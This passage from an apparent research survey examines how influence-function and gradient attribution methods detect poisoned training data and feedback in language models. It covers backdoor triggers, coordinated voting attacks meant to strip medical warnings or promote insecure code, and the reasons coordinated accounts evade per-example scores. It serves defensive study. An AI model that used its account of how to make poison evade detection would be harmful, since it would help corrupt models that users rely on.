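Li and colleagues' harmful-data test had no such refusals among its clean examples, so their method might also score lower on a test that included them. Logs of user feedback contain harmful and clean examples that are even more alike, such as an upvote and a downvote on the same dangerous answer.

### The sentiment-flip test

The detectors above start from known bad behaviour or a trusted set, but a sentiment-flip test is supposed to find poison without knowing the attack. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) calculated influence scores before and after reversing the sentiment of the text, for example by adding a negative phrase. The influence of a normal example should change sign when the meaning changes. If an example's influence is strong and keeps the same sign, the model may be responding to a trigger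 rather than the meaning.

This Li, who did not work on representation gradient tracing, planted 1,000 poisoned examples in a pool of 50,000. Each contained the name "James Bond" and a positive label, to teach a small model, T5-small, to classify text with the name as positive. The test flagged 653 examples, of which 96.5% were clean. It found 23 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, while selecting 653 examples at random would have found about 13.

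Even so, Li reports that the model's behaviour returned to near-clean levels after retraining without the 653 flagged examples. This recovery is hard to attribute to removing the 23 that were poisoned, because the attack had only raised the share of positive classifications across all tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%. Retraining several times, each time without 653 randomly chosen examples, would show whether the recovery depended on removing the flagged ones.

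In a second experiment, Li poisoned 1% of the GSM8K training problems so that a small coding model would answer "James Bond always wins" when a question contained the name. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model stopped producing the phrase. GSM8K has roughly 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisoned ones should have remained. It is unclear why they no longer had any effect.

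The test also relied on more knowledge than its description suggests. In the sentiment experiment, Li calculated influence on the 100 test examples in which the trigger made up the largest share of the text. An operator who could select those examples would already know the trigger and could search for it. An operator who didn't know the trigger could count which names or phrases nearly always appear with the same label. Li tried one alternative that takes little compute, removing the examples with the highest loss, but none of the first 1,000 removed was poisoned.

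### Poison that doesn't resemble its effect

Many attacks leave obvious text that a method that takes less compute can find. In Hillel and colleagues' voting attack, each poisoned upvote rewarded a response that contained the false claim. Once users noticed the claim, an operator could search the logs for it, ask a language model to find paraphrases, and keep the interactions in which someone rewarded it. The operator would not need attribution to find these interactions, but it could still help rank them by how much they changed the model.

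Attribution should be more useful when the poisoned feedback and the resulting behaviour have little text in common. Suppose someone wants a chat assistant to stop warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines. They might upvote answers about cooking and home repair that leave out warnings, and the model might learn to omit warnings in general. A search for medicine names would find none of those votes, and a content classifier would label the answers harmless. A gradient or activation method might link the votes to the missing medical warnings, because training on the votes could change the same internal features that produce those warnings.

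*DATE-LM* comes closest to testing this. Jiao and colleagues trained models on facts in which they had replaced some names with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make word matching a less reliable way to find the source of an answer. With Pythia-1B, word matching placed 31% of the relevant examples in the top 50, activation similarity placed 38%, and LESS, a gradient method, placed 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B, word matching again placed 31%, but activation similarity, though simpler, matched the best gradient method at 63%.

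The relevant examples were still about the same facts as the answers, so the benchmark only partly separates the content of the poison from its effect. None of the six studies planted poison on one subject to cause a behaviour on another. Five had no such cases, and in the sixth, Xiao and Aranguri's harmful requests with formatting instructions closely resembled the preference pairs responsible for the behaviour.

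An operator could run the missing test on its own training system. It would plant votes for cooking and home-repair answers that lack warnings, then compare models trained with and without those votes to check that they also reduced medical warnings. Next it would rank all the interactions four ways: with a text search, a language-model judge, activation similarity and an influence method. It would remove the same number from the top of each ranking and retrain. A fifth set of models, trained after removing random interactions, would show how much the results vary by chance. If the influence method restored more of the medical warnings than the judge did, the operator would have a reason to spend the compute on it.

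## Tracing behaviour when the model generates its own training data

When Xiao and Aranguri removed suspect pairs from OLMo 2's preference data, the remaining pairs stayed the same, because language models had written all the responses before training began. An operator that keeps retraining on live use has no such fixed dataset, because it trains each new model on users' reactions to the previous model's responses. If a particular early interaction had not happened, the next model would have been slightly different, and so would later interactions.

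### How early poison acts through honest users

Suppose a coding assistant switches off a security check in 10% of its suggestions for one task. A poisoner accepts many of these suggestions, and the next update raises the rate to 20%. In the next round, 1,000 honest users ask for help with the task and accept any code that runs. They accept 200 insecure suggestions, when they would otherwise have accepted 100. If each of the 200 adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate, it rises to 30%. Accurate attribution scores for that round would trace the increase to honest users, but half of the insecure suggestions they accepted exist only because of the poisoner.

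The poison therefore reaches the final model along two paths, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, name as follows:

- Optimisation effect: poisoned interaction → changed weights → different starting point for later training
- Sampling effect: poisoned interaction → changed weights → different responses and reactions → different data for later training

Researchers designed influence functions and TracIn for fixed datasets, where only the optimisation effect exists. The sampling effect is harder to calculate because the model picks its words at random, according to their probabilities. A tiny change in the weights changes the probability of an insecure suggestion, but the suggestion in the log is either insecure or it isn't. An investigator therefore can't take the gradient of a logged response with respect to the weights that produced it, as they can with a loss. Hu, Wu and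 colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that errors in scores that ignore the sampling effect could compound exponentially over the rounds.

### Replaying the log or collecting new data

To estimate how much the poison caused, an investigator has to decide what would have happened without it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define this. In a replay, training skips the suspect interaction's update, and the altered model then trains on the original later log. In what Rege calls a conditional intervention, history stays the same up to the suspect interaction and training skips its update, but the altered model then collects new data.

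In the coding example, a replay without the poison starts at 10%, trains on the same 200 accepted suggestions, and ends at 20%. If the altered model collects new data instead, users accept only 100 insecure suggestions and the rate ends at 15%. The real rate was 30%, so a replay attributes 10 points to the poison, while collecting new data attributes 15. Rege derives the general relationship:

effect with new data = average effect in replays + effect of the change in later data

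Here that is 15 = 10 + 5.

The two answers can have opposite signs. Rege gives an example with a bandit, a simple learner that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. Something similar could happen to a chat assistant. Suppose poison raises the rate at which it recommends a supplement from 10% to 20%. Users notice and vote the recommendation down until the rate is 5%. Without the poison, nobody would have noticed and the rate would have stayed at 10%, so the poison lowered the final rate by five points. A replay without the poison would still include all the downvotes, which might push the rate down to 2%. The investigator would then conclude that the poison had raised the rate by three points.

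Rege proves that replays can't, in general, recover the effect with new data, even if the investigator knows how likely each possible later log was under the original model and how the altered model would have responded to training on it. The investigator can recover the effect by reweighting the log if the model affects later data only through its choice of response and the probability of each choice is known. In the coding example, insecure suggestions made up 20% of the log but would have made up 10% without the poison, so each counts as 0.5. The others each count as 90/80, or 1.125. The reweighted log then contains 100 insecure suggestions and 900 others, the proportions expected without the poison. This method requires that the original model had some chance of producing every response the altered model might produce.

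A live service rarely meets these conditions. A user who gets a bad answer may ask a different follow-up question, or leave. The operator knows its model's probabilities but can't find out how last month's users would have reacted to different responses. It could simulate those users with a reward model, but a reward model trained on the same votes may be poisoned too.

Simulation also takes a lot of computing, since the altered model has to generate new responses. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) needed about 320 seconds to generate one batch of responses of up to 8,192 tokens with a 1.5-billion-weight model, and 36 seconds to compute a gradient from it. To avoid generating new responses, they stored several for each prompt before training the model. When they later scored a prompt, they multiplied each stored token's contribution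 by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This approximation is reasonable if the model stays close to its starting point. They used the scores to choose useful maths prompts, and training on 10% of the data at each stage took 2.66 times fewer steps. They didn't look for poison, but an investigator could use stored responses in a similar way.

### Scoring one round at a time

Hu and colleagues avoid the sampling effect by scoring each round separately. A round's data is fixed once the model has collected it, so an ordinary gradient method can estimate how each record contributed to that round's update.

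They developed this local framework for PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far one round can change the model. Each record contains a situation s, the action a that the model took, and an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better it was than the model's usual result in that situation. For a language model, s is the prompt and a is the response. Hu and colleagues define two targets:

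action target = log p(a | s)

return target = average of [log p(a | s) × advantage] over a reference set of records

The action target measures how likely the model is to take a particular action, such as recommending the supplement. The return target rises when the model becomes more likely to take actions that beat its average, so it stands in for the expected total reward. It doesn't require a separate trusted set, because Hu and colleagues use the same round's records as the reference. They score each record with TracIn.

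In a small grid game, the records that most reduced the return target often had advantages with the wrong sign. For example, the model had moved away from the goal, but the estimated advantage was positive. For the action target, the highest-scoring records changed during training. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced the habit of slowing down behind another car. At first, almost any record that rewarded slowing down scored highly. Later, the top records were those in which the car was close behind another. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and largely noise. To find where a behaviour came from, an investigator should therefore score the rounds in which it was growing. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also reports that one example's influence on another can peak or change sign as a language model develops.

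Hu and colleagues turned the return target into a filter called iterative influence-based filtering, or IIF. In each round the operator:

1. lets the current model collect data,
2. scores every record using the weights at the start of the round,
3. discards some or all of the records with negative scores,
4. trains on the rest, and uses the new model to collect the next round's data.

In games and simulated robot control, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training, while discarding random records made training worse. Removing every record with a negative score was often too much. In the more complex environments, removing only the worst eighth of them, or fewer, worked better. Hu and colleagues think this is because the effects of records don't simply add up.

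They also tried IIF on a language model. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, continued prompts that could lead to toxic text, and a toxicity classifier scored each 30-token continuation. The researchers removed about half of the 256 responses in each round. The filtered model reached the standard model's level in about a third of the rounds, then surpassed it. It also produced less toxic text on different prompts, according to a different classifier. With the return target above, the final model was no better than standard PPO. It did better only when the target gave each whole response the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's score arrives.

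Calculating influence took only 2.15 seconds of a 45-second round, while a standard round took 88 seconds because it trained on twice as much data. Hu and colleagues kept the overhead low by using only one checkpoint per round and calculating the dot products without storing each response's full gradient. The time saved by training on less data depends on the length of the responses. Generating 30-token responses took less than two seconds per round, so training took nearly all the time. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, generating long responses took most of the time, so training on half as much data would save proportionally less.

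None of these experiments contained poisoned feedback, and IIF with its usual target would probably be a poor defence against it. The advantages come from the rewards, so if a poisoner rewards an insecure suggestion, the return target treats writing it as an improvement. The poisoned record then raises the target, and IIF keeps it. An honest user's rejection of the same suggestion may get a negative score if poisoned acceptances outnumber rejections. An operator looking for poison should instead use the action target with the bad answer, or a target built from a trusted set.

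The local framework's larger limitation is that it can't find causes older than the current round's data. A service that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, might go through more than thirty rounds in a week. If users notice the insecure code on Friday, scores for the current round will at best show who is still reinforcing it. An operator that saved the earlier checkpoints and interactions could score each round with the new target to see which records pushed the model towards the behaviour, but it still wouldn't know which honest interactions existed only because of earlier poison. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't correspond to a clear claim about what would have happened without a given record.

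### Following an effect into later rounds

Two later projects try to extend scores across rounds. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* estimates how one record affects a model several rounds later, but keeps the later data fixed. Its scores correlated strongly with retraining results under that assumption. Liu and colleagues do include the sampling effect.

Their method, RL-IF, tracks a list of numbers Δ, the difference that leaving out an interaction would make to the weights. Just after the update that used the interaction, Δ is the interaction's own contribution to that update with the sign reversed, because leaving the interaction out undoes that contribution. At each training step in a later round, Δ changes as follows:

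new Δ = Δ − (η/b) · H · Δ − (η/b) · Σ ∇L(x) · [∇log p(x) · Δ₀]

Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of records in the batch, H is the sum of their Hessians, which describe how the gradients change with the weights, and Δ₀ is the value of Δ at the start of the round. The term with H gives the optimisation effect, which adjusts Δ because the altered model would have had different gradients on the same data. The last term gives the sampling effect. For each later record x, the bracket estimates how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce it. This estimate is possible because the probability of a response can be differentiated, even though the response itself can't. Multiplying the estimate by ∇L(x) gives the change in the training step. In the convention used here, the influence score is −∇B · Δ at the end of training.

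A score from one round can mislead. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some records looked harmful when measured over a short period but helped in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in each landing attempt.

Liu and colleagues then removed sets of records in two simulated robot tasks, retrained over two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the sets perfectly.

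| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but correlations of about 0.2 are still low. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, so Liu and colleagues suggest that operators can often leave it out. They also prove a limit on the error this causes after R later rounds:

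(e · R)^α − 1

This is a fraction of an upper limit on the optimisation effect. The constant α depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the loss and the model's probabilities change with the weights. After 100 rounds, the limit is about 6% if α is 0.01, but 75% if α is 0.1. The proof also assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the suspect interaction. An operator that trains indefinitely on new feedback might keep the rate constant.

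Both the experiment and the proof give limited reassurance about live feedback. The experiment's two rounds leave little time for a change in behaviour to reinforce itself. The formula for p(x) covers the model's choices but not how people change their prompts and votes in response, and an investigator cannot reweight the log for the same reason.

Research on continual fine-tuning, in which an operator trains a model on one dataset after another, may reduce the computation needed for repeated scoring. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) connects data attribution with forgetting and, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, tests ways to rank training examples without calculating a separate gradient for each one. The examples come from a fixed pool, so the test doesn't address data that the model helped to create.

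### Comparing each response with the rest of its batch

An operator that trains every few hours may not know which behaviour to look for. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, propose a filter that needs neither a target nor a trusted set. It compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of its batch:

score(z) = average over the batch of [∇L(x) · ∇L(z)]

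Training skips examples with negative scores. The average includes z itself, so an example with a very large gradient can avoid a negative score even if it disagrees with the other examples. Jia and colleagues therefore also tested a version that leaves z out of the average.

In a grid game where the model had to find a key and unlock a door, both versions learned faster than IIF. The researchers also trained a one-billion-weight language model on school maths problems with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. When they corrupted the order of the rewards for 20% of prompts, the model's accuracy after ordinary training was 47.3%, almost the same as before training. With the filter, it reached 54.1%. In a DPO experiment with 40% of preference pairs corrupted, the version that leaves z out reached 52.0% accuracy on new preferences, compared with 48.6% for a filter based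 on the model's own preference margins. Guessing would give 50%, so the filter prevented some damage, but the model still learned very little about the preferences.

The method assumes that most gradients in a batch point in a useful direction. That is plausible for random corruption but not for coordinated poison, which pushes the model in one direction. The assumption is especially easy to break under GRPO because the filter compares responses to the same prompt. A poisoner who writes the prompt and rates all the responses supplies every reward in the comparison, so none of the gradients may come from honest feedback. Poison on a narrow subject can also pass the filter in a mixed batch. The dot products between its gradient and those of the other examples can be close to zero, in which case its own positive contribution to the average would keep it in.

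### BehaviorTrace: a planted cause that the scores missed

Higher rewards and faster training don't show that a method can identify the records behind a particular behaviour. Nautiyal tested for this ability by planting a cause of a behaviour and then looking for it. He worked alone and used one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in three runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. He released the testing software as BehaviorTrace.

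The planted behaviour was to reply with the invented word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained another invented word, "frobnitz". Ten written examples first gave the model a tendency to do this. It was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus if they contained QZXBT, much as a poisoner might reward some of the bad responses for a while and then stop. The attribution methods had to find the roughly 1,400 to 1,500 rollouts, out of 16,000, that received the bonus.

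The bonus affected the model's behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus stayed available throughout training, Nautiyal retrained without the rewarded rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share in any run. The test had only 20 prompts, so the smallest drop was three responses, but the share fell in all three runs.

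Nautiyal then ranked all the rollouts with several methods. For each method, he took as many rollouts from the top of the list as had earned the bonus overall, and calculated what share of them had earned it.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised TracIn | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn over several checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
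| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

A score of 0.40 looks impressive next to 0.09. But ranking by the size of the gradient, with no information about the behaviour, did as well as or better than every targeted method in two of the three runs. It could do this because of how GRPO calculates the advantage of each response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

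If four responses earn rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 0.08, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, because the formula divides out the size of the bonus. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A large gradient therefore mostly shows that many groups in that step had unequal rewards, and Nautiyal's bonus made them unequal. The size of the gradient showed when the bonus was available but did not identify the rollouts that had earned it.

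Within the early period, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, which was now between 0.43 and 0.47 because nearly half of those rollouts had earned the bonus. The methods had little room to do better because Nautiyal had saved one combined gradient for each step, so all 16 rollouts in a step got the same score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance. A method modelled on Hu and colleagues' local framework scored zero over the whole run because it covered only recent rollouts, and the bonus had ended long before.

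### Scores for single rollouts and single words

Nautiyal needed a gradient for each rollout to separate rollouts within a step. Because his logs held only hashes, he generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. He then tested whether the methods ranked responses containing QZXBT above other responses to the same prompt. This is easier than identifying which rollouts taught the model the word, but the results were still unstable.

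One problem was fluency, the average probability per token that the model assigns to a response. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it tended to have a low probability, so fluency alone could predict which responses contained the word. In one run, the chance that a response with QZXBT outranked one without it was 72% when Nautiyal ranked by fluency, 72% by gradient size and 67% by renormalised TracIn. A high influence score might therefore show only that a response was typical of the current model. An operator would face the same problem once most responses showed the bad behaviour.

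After a statistical correction for fluency, the results varied between runs. Guessing would score 50%. Renormalised TracIn, which compares gradient directions, scored 49%, 62% and 63%, while gradient size scored 73%, 52% and 74%, so direction worked only in the second and third runs and size only in the first and third. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the second run's checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 62% to 53%, which he couldn't distinguish from chance. An investigator with only one of these two sets could have concluded either that direction works on this model or that it doesn't, depending on the set.

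One signal did appear in all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient from only the tokens that spell QZXBT and compared it with a target built from places where the model had used the word naturally. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When he built the target by inserting QZXBT at the start of a reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The few tokens that carry the behaviour have little effect on the gradient of a long response, so scoring suspicious phrases separately may work better than scoring whole responses. However, an invented word is an unusually easy case because the model reads and writes it with the same set of weights, where matching gradients are easy to find. Flattery or a missing safety warning is spread over a whole response, so there is no obvious place to look for a match.

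Nautiyal notes that a text search for QZXBT, combined with a check of the reward, also nearly reproduces the correct list of planted rollouts. The experiment therefore can't show how much attribution would help with a behaviour that leaves no distinctive words. It also covers only one small model and one training method, and he expects the connection between gradient size and the bonus to differ under PPO or DPO. He concentrated the cause in a short period because earlier work had found that the causes of flattery were spread across a whole preference dataset, and probe-based attribution couldn't filter them out without removing much of the data.

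### Checks before acting on a score

Nautiyal's checklist would help an operator avoid the errors he found:

- Rank the interactions by gradient size alone. If this does as well as the targeted method, the target has added nothing.
- Calculate the best score the method could possibly get with the data available. If it is barely above chance, save gradients for individual responses before testing anything else.
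- Confirm that the compressed gradient includes the weights and tokens involved in the behaviour.
- Build the target from responses in which the behaviour occurred naturally.
- Rank the interactions by fluency, and compare responses that the model finds about equally probable.
- Repeat the analysis with new training runs and newly generated responses. The usual error margins from a single run don't include either source of variation.

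An operator can't easily repeat a training run that depended on live users, but it can test its attribution method by planting a behaviour in a simulated version of its system. It could reward a harmless phrase in a few early rounds, stop, and check several updates later whether the method finds the rewarded responses. The test should include simulated honest users who accept the phrase after the planted rewards have ended, to show whether the scores identify the original source or only the people who repeated it. The operator could then retrain without the rewarded responses, collecting new data during the run, to measure how much of the behaviour the planted rewards had caused.

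## Finding coordinated accounts whose separate effects are small

An attacker with forty accounts can cast one vote from each, so every account stays under any per-user limit and no single vote changes the model much. A method that ranks interactions one at a time may give each of these votes an ordinary score, even if together they determine the model's answer. Adding up the scores of a suspected group helps only partly, because the group's influence can be several times the sum.

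### Sixty votes on one question

Suppose 60 accounts vote on which of two answers a model should give to a question. Twelve honest users choose the true answer, while eight honest users and 40 coordinated accounts choose the false one. Training fits the probability of the true answer to that answer's share of the votes, which is 12/60, or 0.20. Without the coordinated votes, the probability would be 12/20, or 0.60.

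Take the target behaviour to be the log-odds of the false answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the true answer. The 40 coordinated votes then have a group influence of

log(48/12) − log(8/12) = log 6 ≈ 1.79

The influence function scores each vote by dividing its gradient by the combined curvature of all 60 votes. This model has only one weight, so both are single numbers. A vote for the false answer has a gradient of 0.2, the probability that the model assigns to the true answer. A vote for the true answer has a gradient of −0.8. Each vote adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the curvature, for a total of 9.6. A vote for the false answer therefore scores 0.2/9.6 ≈ 0.021, and a vote for the true answer scores −0.8/9.6 ≈ −0.083.

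| Votes | Number | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, for the true answer | 12 | −0.083 | −1.00 |
| Honest, for the false answer | 8 | 0.021 | 0.17 |
| Coordinated, for the false answer | 40 | 0.021 | 0.83 |

The scores of the coordinated votes add up to 0.83, less than half of the votes' real combined effect. Each score is accurate on its own, since removing one coordinated vote changes the log-odds by 0.021, so the error comes from adding the scores.

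An investigator who looked for the largest scores, ignoring sign, would flag the wrong people, because each honest vote for the truth has a score four times the size of a coordinated vote's. Keeping the signs avoids that mistake, but the eight honest users who were wrong still get the same score as the attackers.

Each of the attacker's votes also looks less suspicious as the attack grows. In this model, the size of a vote's score is one divided by the number of votes for the same answer, here 1/48 or 1/12. If the attacker used 400 accounts instead of 40, each vote would score 0.0025. Those scores would sum to 0.98, while the real effect would be 3.93. The sum would stay below 1 however many accounts the attacker used.

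### Why the effects don't add up

The main reason in this example is redundancy, since each coordinated vote supports the same answer as 47 other votes. If the operator removed the coordinated votes one by one, the first removal would change the log-odds by log(48/47), or 0.021, and the fortieth by log(9/8), or 0.118. A score calculated with all the votes in place measures only the effect of the first removal.

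Saturation lowers the scores further, as in the two-feature example. Once the false answer has a probability of 80%, another vote for it has a gradient of 0.2, compared with 0.5 when the two answers were equally likely. Honest votes for the true answer have large gradients because the attackers have outvoted them.

A third problem is that removing many votes changes the curvature. The influence function divides the coordinated votes' effect by the total curvature of 9.6, but those votes supply 6.4 of it, or two thirds. Using only the other votes' curvature, 3.2, gives an estimate of 40 × 0.2/3.2 = 2.5. This is now too high, because the curvature of each remaining vote rises from 0.16 to 0.24 as the true answer recovers.

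Finally, some poisoned examples work only together. Two examples might each do nothing without the other. Removing either one then ends the behaviour, so their separate effects add up to more than the effect of removing both. A sum of scores can therefore be too high for such examples, although it is too low for redundant ones.

Copies can amplify the first problem a great deal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the exact effect for linear regression. If a dataset contains c copies of an example, then

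effect of removing all c copies = [c · (1 − h)/(1 − c · h)] × effect of removing one

Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly one copy determines the model's prediction for that input. If h is 0.02, removing all 40 copies has 196 times the effect of removing one.

Statisticians call it masking when outliers hide one another, as the coordinated votes do in the sixty-vote example. They call it swamping when outliers make ordinary points look abnormal, as the coordinated votes do to the honest votes for the truth.

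### Estimating a group's effect without retraining

Despite these problems, summed scores often rank groups roughly correctly by their actual effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, choosing examples that shared features, had similar gradients, or had high influence. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They then retrained a logistic regression model without each group. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions usually understated the size of the effect.

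Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups by estimating the influence of each paid worker who wrote examples for MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining, and the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to score accounts, although the model was again logistic regression and the workers were not trying to hide.

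The same paper constructs cases in which the ranking fails, including some where the predicted effect has the wrong sign. For groups of copies, the underestimate is worst when few other examples affect the same part of the model. A coordinated group that targets an obscure supplement could therefore have a larger real effect than an honest group that votes on a popular medicine, yet rank below it. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reports that methods for finding small influential groups can also fail on natural data that nobody has attacked.

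Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tried to correct the underestimate by adding a term for how examples in the group affect one another. This term is negligible for a single example but grows with the square of the group's size. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits, the correction improved the estimate's correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55%. Neither estimate was good on deep networks. On the sixty votes, their formula gives 2.5, which is too high because the formula assumes that the curvature of each vote barely changes.

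Two later corrections would also miss most of the sixty-vote attack. One, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), adjusts each example's score for the curvature that example contributes, then adds the scores as before. Its estimates closely matched retraining for simple classifiers of images, sound and text, but its theory assumes that examples have little effect on one another. In the sixty-vote example, the adjustment raises the sum only from 0.83 to 0.85.

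*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples in a group to the ordinary sum of their individual influences. The term depends on how the target curves as the weights change. The paper tests it on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and small model. The ordinary sum correlated strongly with the results of retraining in the easiest case and hardly at all in the harder ones. Adding the new term improved the rank correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. But the term corrects only for the target's curvature, not for how the weights respond when a group is removed. In the sixty-vote model, the log-odds is linear in the weight, so the correction is zero.

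Another approach is to remove the top-scoring example, retrain, score the rest again, and repeat. In the experiments on subset selection, this found more influential groups than a single ranking did for linear regression, classification and a small neural network. It can still miss a cluster of copies if a different example has the highest score at the start, because it never reverses its first choice. It also can't distinguish between examples that have the same effect, so if an investigator used signed scores to remove 40 of the 48 votes for the false answer, about 33 would be coordinated and seven honest.

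### Choosing sets for language models

Recent experiments on language models show that scoring examples separately can miss their combined effect, but the experiments tested selecting training data rather than detecting a hidden group. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to train Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Models trained on the examples with the highest separate influence scores averaged 57.3 on the tasks' accuracy measures, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9.

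The top-ranked examples did badly because they were too similar. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) likewise criticizes selecting examples by their separate scores, because this counts the value of near-duplicates repeatedly. Copies are wasteful when choosing training data, but an investigator would benefit from seeing forty copies of a poisoned vote together at the top of a list. Redundancy and saturation may instead leave all forty in the middle of the ranking.

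*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of backdoor examples for fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. With the same number of trial runs, sets chosen jointly produced the planted behaviour in 77% of tests on average, compared with 56% for sets chosen by adding up each example's separate score. In one experiment, the planted behaviour appeared in 76% of tests with four examples chosen to work together, 49% with the four that worked best separately, and none with four copies of the single best example.

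An investigator can't assume that the examples with the highest individual scores form the most harmful group. Muhamed and colleagues' sets contained only two to five examples, each with a full written response, so their figures don't show how often votes would combine in the same way.

Xiao and Aranguri came closer to an investigator's task when they removed all the data from four suspicious models, but their data had source labels. An operator has no such labels for coordinated accounts and first has to work out which ones belong together.

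### Scoring accounts

The simplest start is to add up the signed scores of each account's interactions. Suppose each of the forty attackers also casts 29 ordinary votes on other questions, each of which typically affects the target by up to 0.005 in either direction. Together, these votes typically add up to about 0.005 × √29 ≈ 0.027, more than the 0.021 from the poisoned vote, so no single account would stand out.

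Adding up all forty accounts would reveal the attack. The poisoned votes contribute 0.83, while the ordinary votes typically contribute about 0.027 × √40 ≈ 0.17 in either direction. The signal grows in proportion to the number of accounts, while the noise grows only with its square root. But the investigator has to know which accounts to combine. The total also still understates the group's effect, so it shows only that the group stands out.

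A busy honest user can also reach a high total through thousands of tiny scores, but averaging over all of an account's interactions would hide a single poisoned vote. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by averaging only each contributor's highest scores. It scores each example with renormalised TracIn, which measures how similar the example's gradient is to that of an observed error. In experiments with images, averaging the top 32 scores worked well for several attacks. Averaging fewer could leave out some of the poison, and averaging more let harmless examples dilute it.

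They compared this with removing one contributor's data at a time, using an approximate form of unlearning, which changes a trained model to undo the effect of some of its data. Their image dataset had ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. In an attack that mislabelled one subgroup of images, unlearning identified 92% of malicious contributors when there was only one, but 1.6% when there were four. The detection rate for gradient similarity fell less, from 72% to 24%. The thresholds were strict, and neither method wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of honest contributors in these tests.

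The difference arises because redundancy weakens the effect of removing one contributor but doesn't change the similarity between a vote's gradient and the target at fixed weights. In the sixty-vote example, every vote for the false answer has a cosine similarity of 1 with the target, and every vote for the truth has one of −1.

Gradient similarity ranked the malicious contributors less accurately than unlearning in one attack, which subtly altered images without changing their labels. Rose and colleagues assume that most contributors are honest, and they tested small classifiers with 10 or 20 contributors. A public service has millions of accounts, and attackers may be the majority of those giving feedback on an obscure question.

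### Grouping interactions and accounts

To decide which accounts to combine, an investigator can first cluster the interactions by gradient direction and by content. Gradient clusters contain votes that change the model in similar ways, and content clusters contain prompts and responses with similar wording or meaning. The investigator needs both because content alone would group an upvote and a downvote on the same false answer, while gradient direction separates them. Gradients could also group votes for cooking and home-repair answers that omit warnings, even though those answers have little text in common.

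Interactions with high influence scores will have somewhat similar gradients even if nobody coordinated them, because the investigator selected them for having gradients that point in the same direction. If each gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target and otherwise points in a random direction, the cosine between two of them will average about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is far above the level typical of unrelated gradients. The investigator can avoid this false similarity by subtracting the part of each gradient that lies along the target, then clustering what remains.

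Even perfect clustering of this kind would group the eight honest votes for the false answer with the forty coordinated ones. To separate them, the investigator needs evidence about the accounts that doesn't come from the votes, such as a shared payment card, device or network, or registrations made minutes apart. Similar prompts are weaker evidence because they already helped form the cluster.

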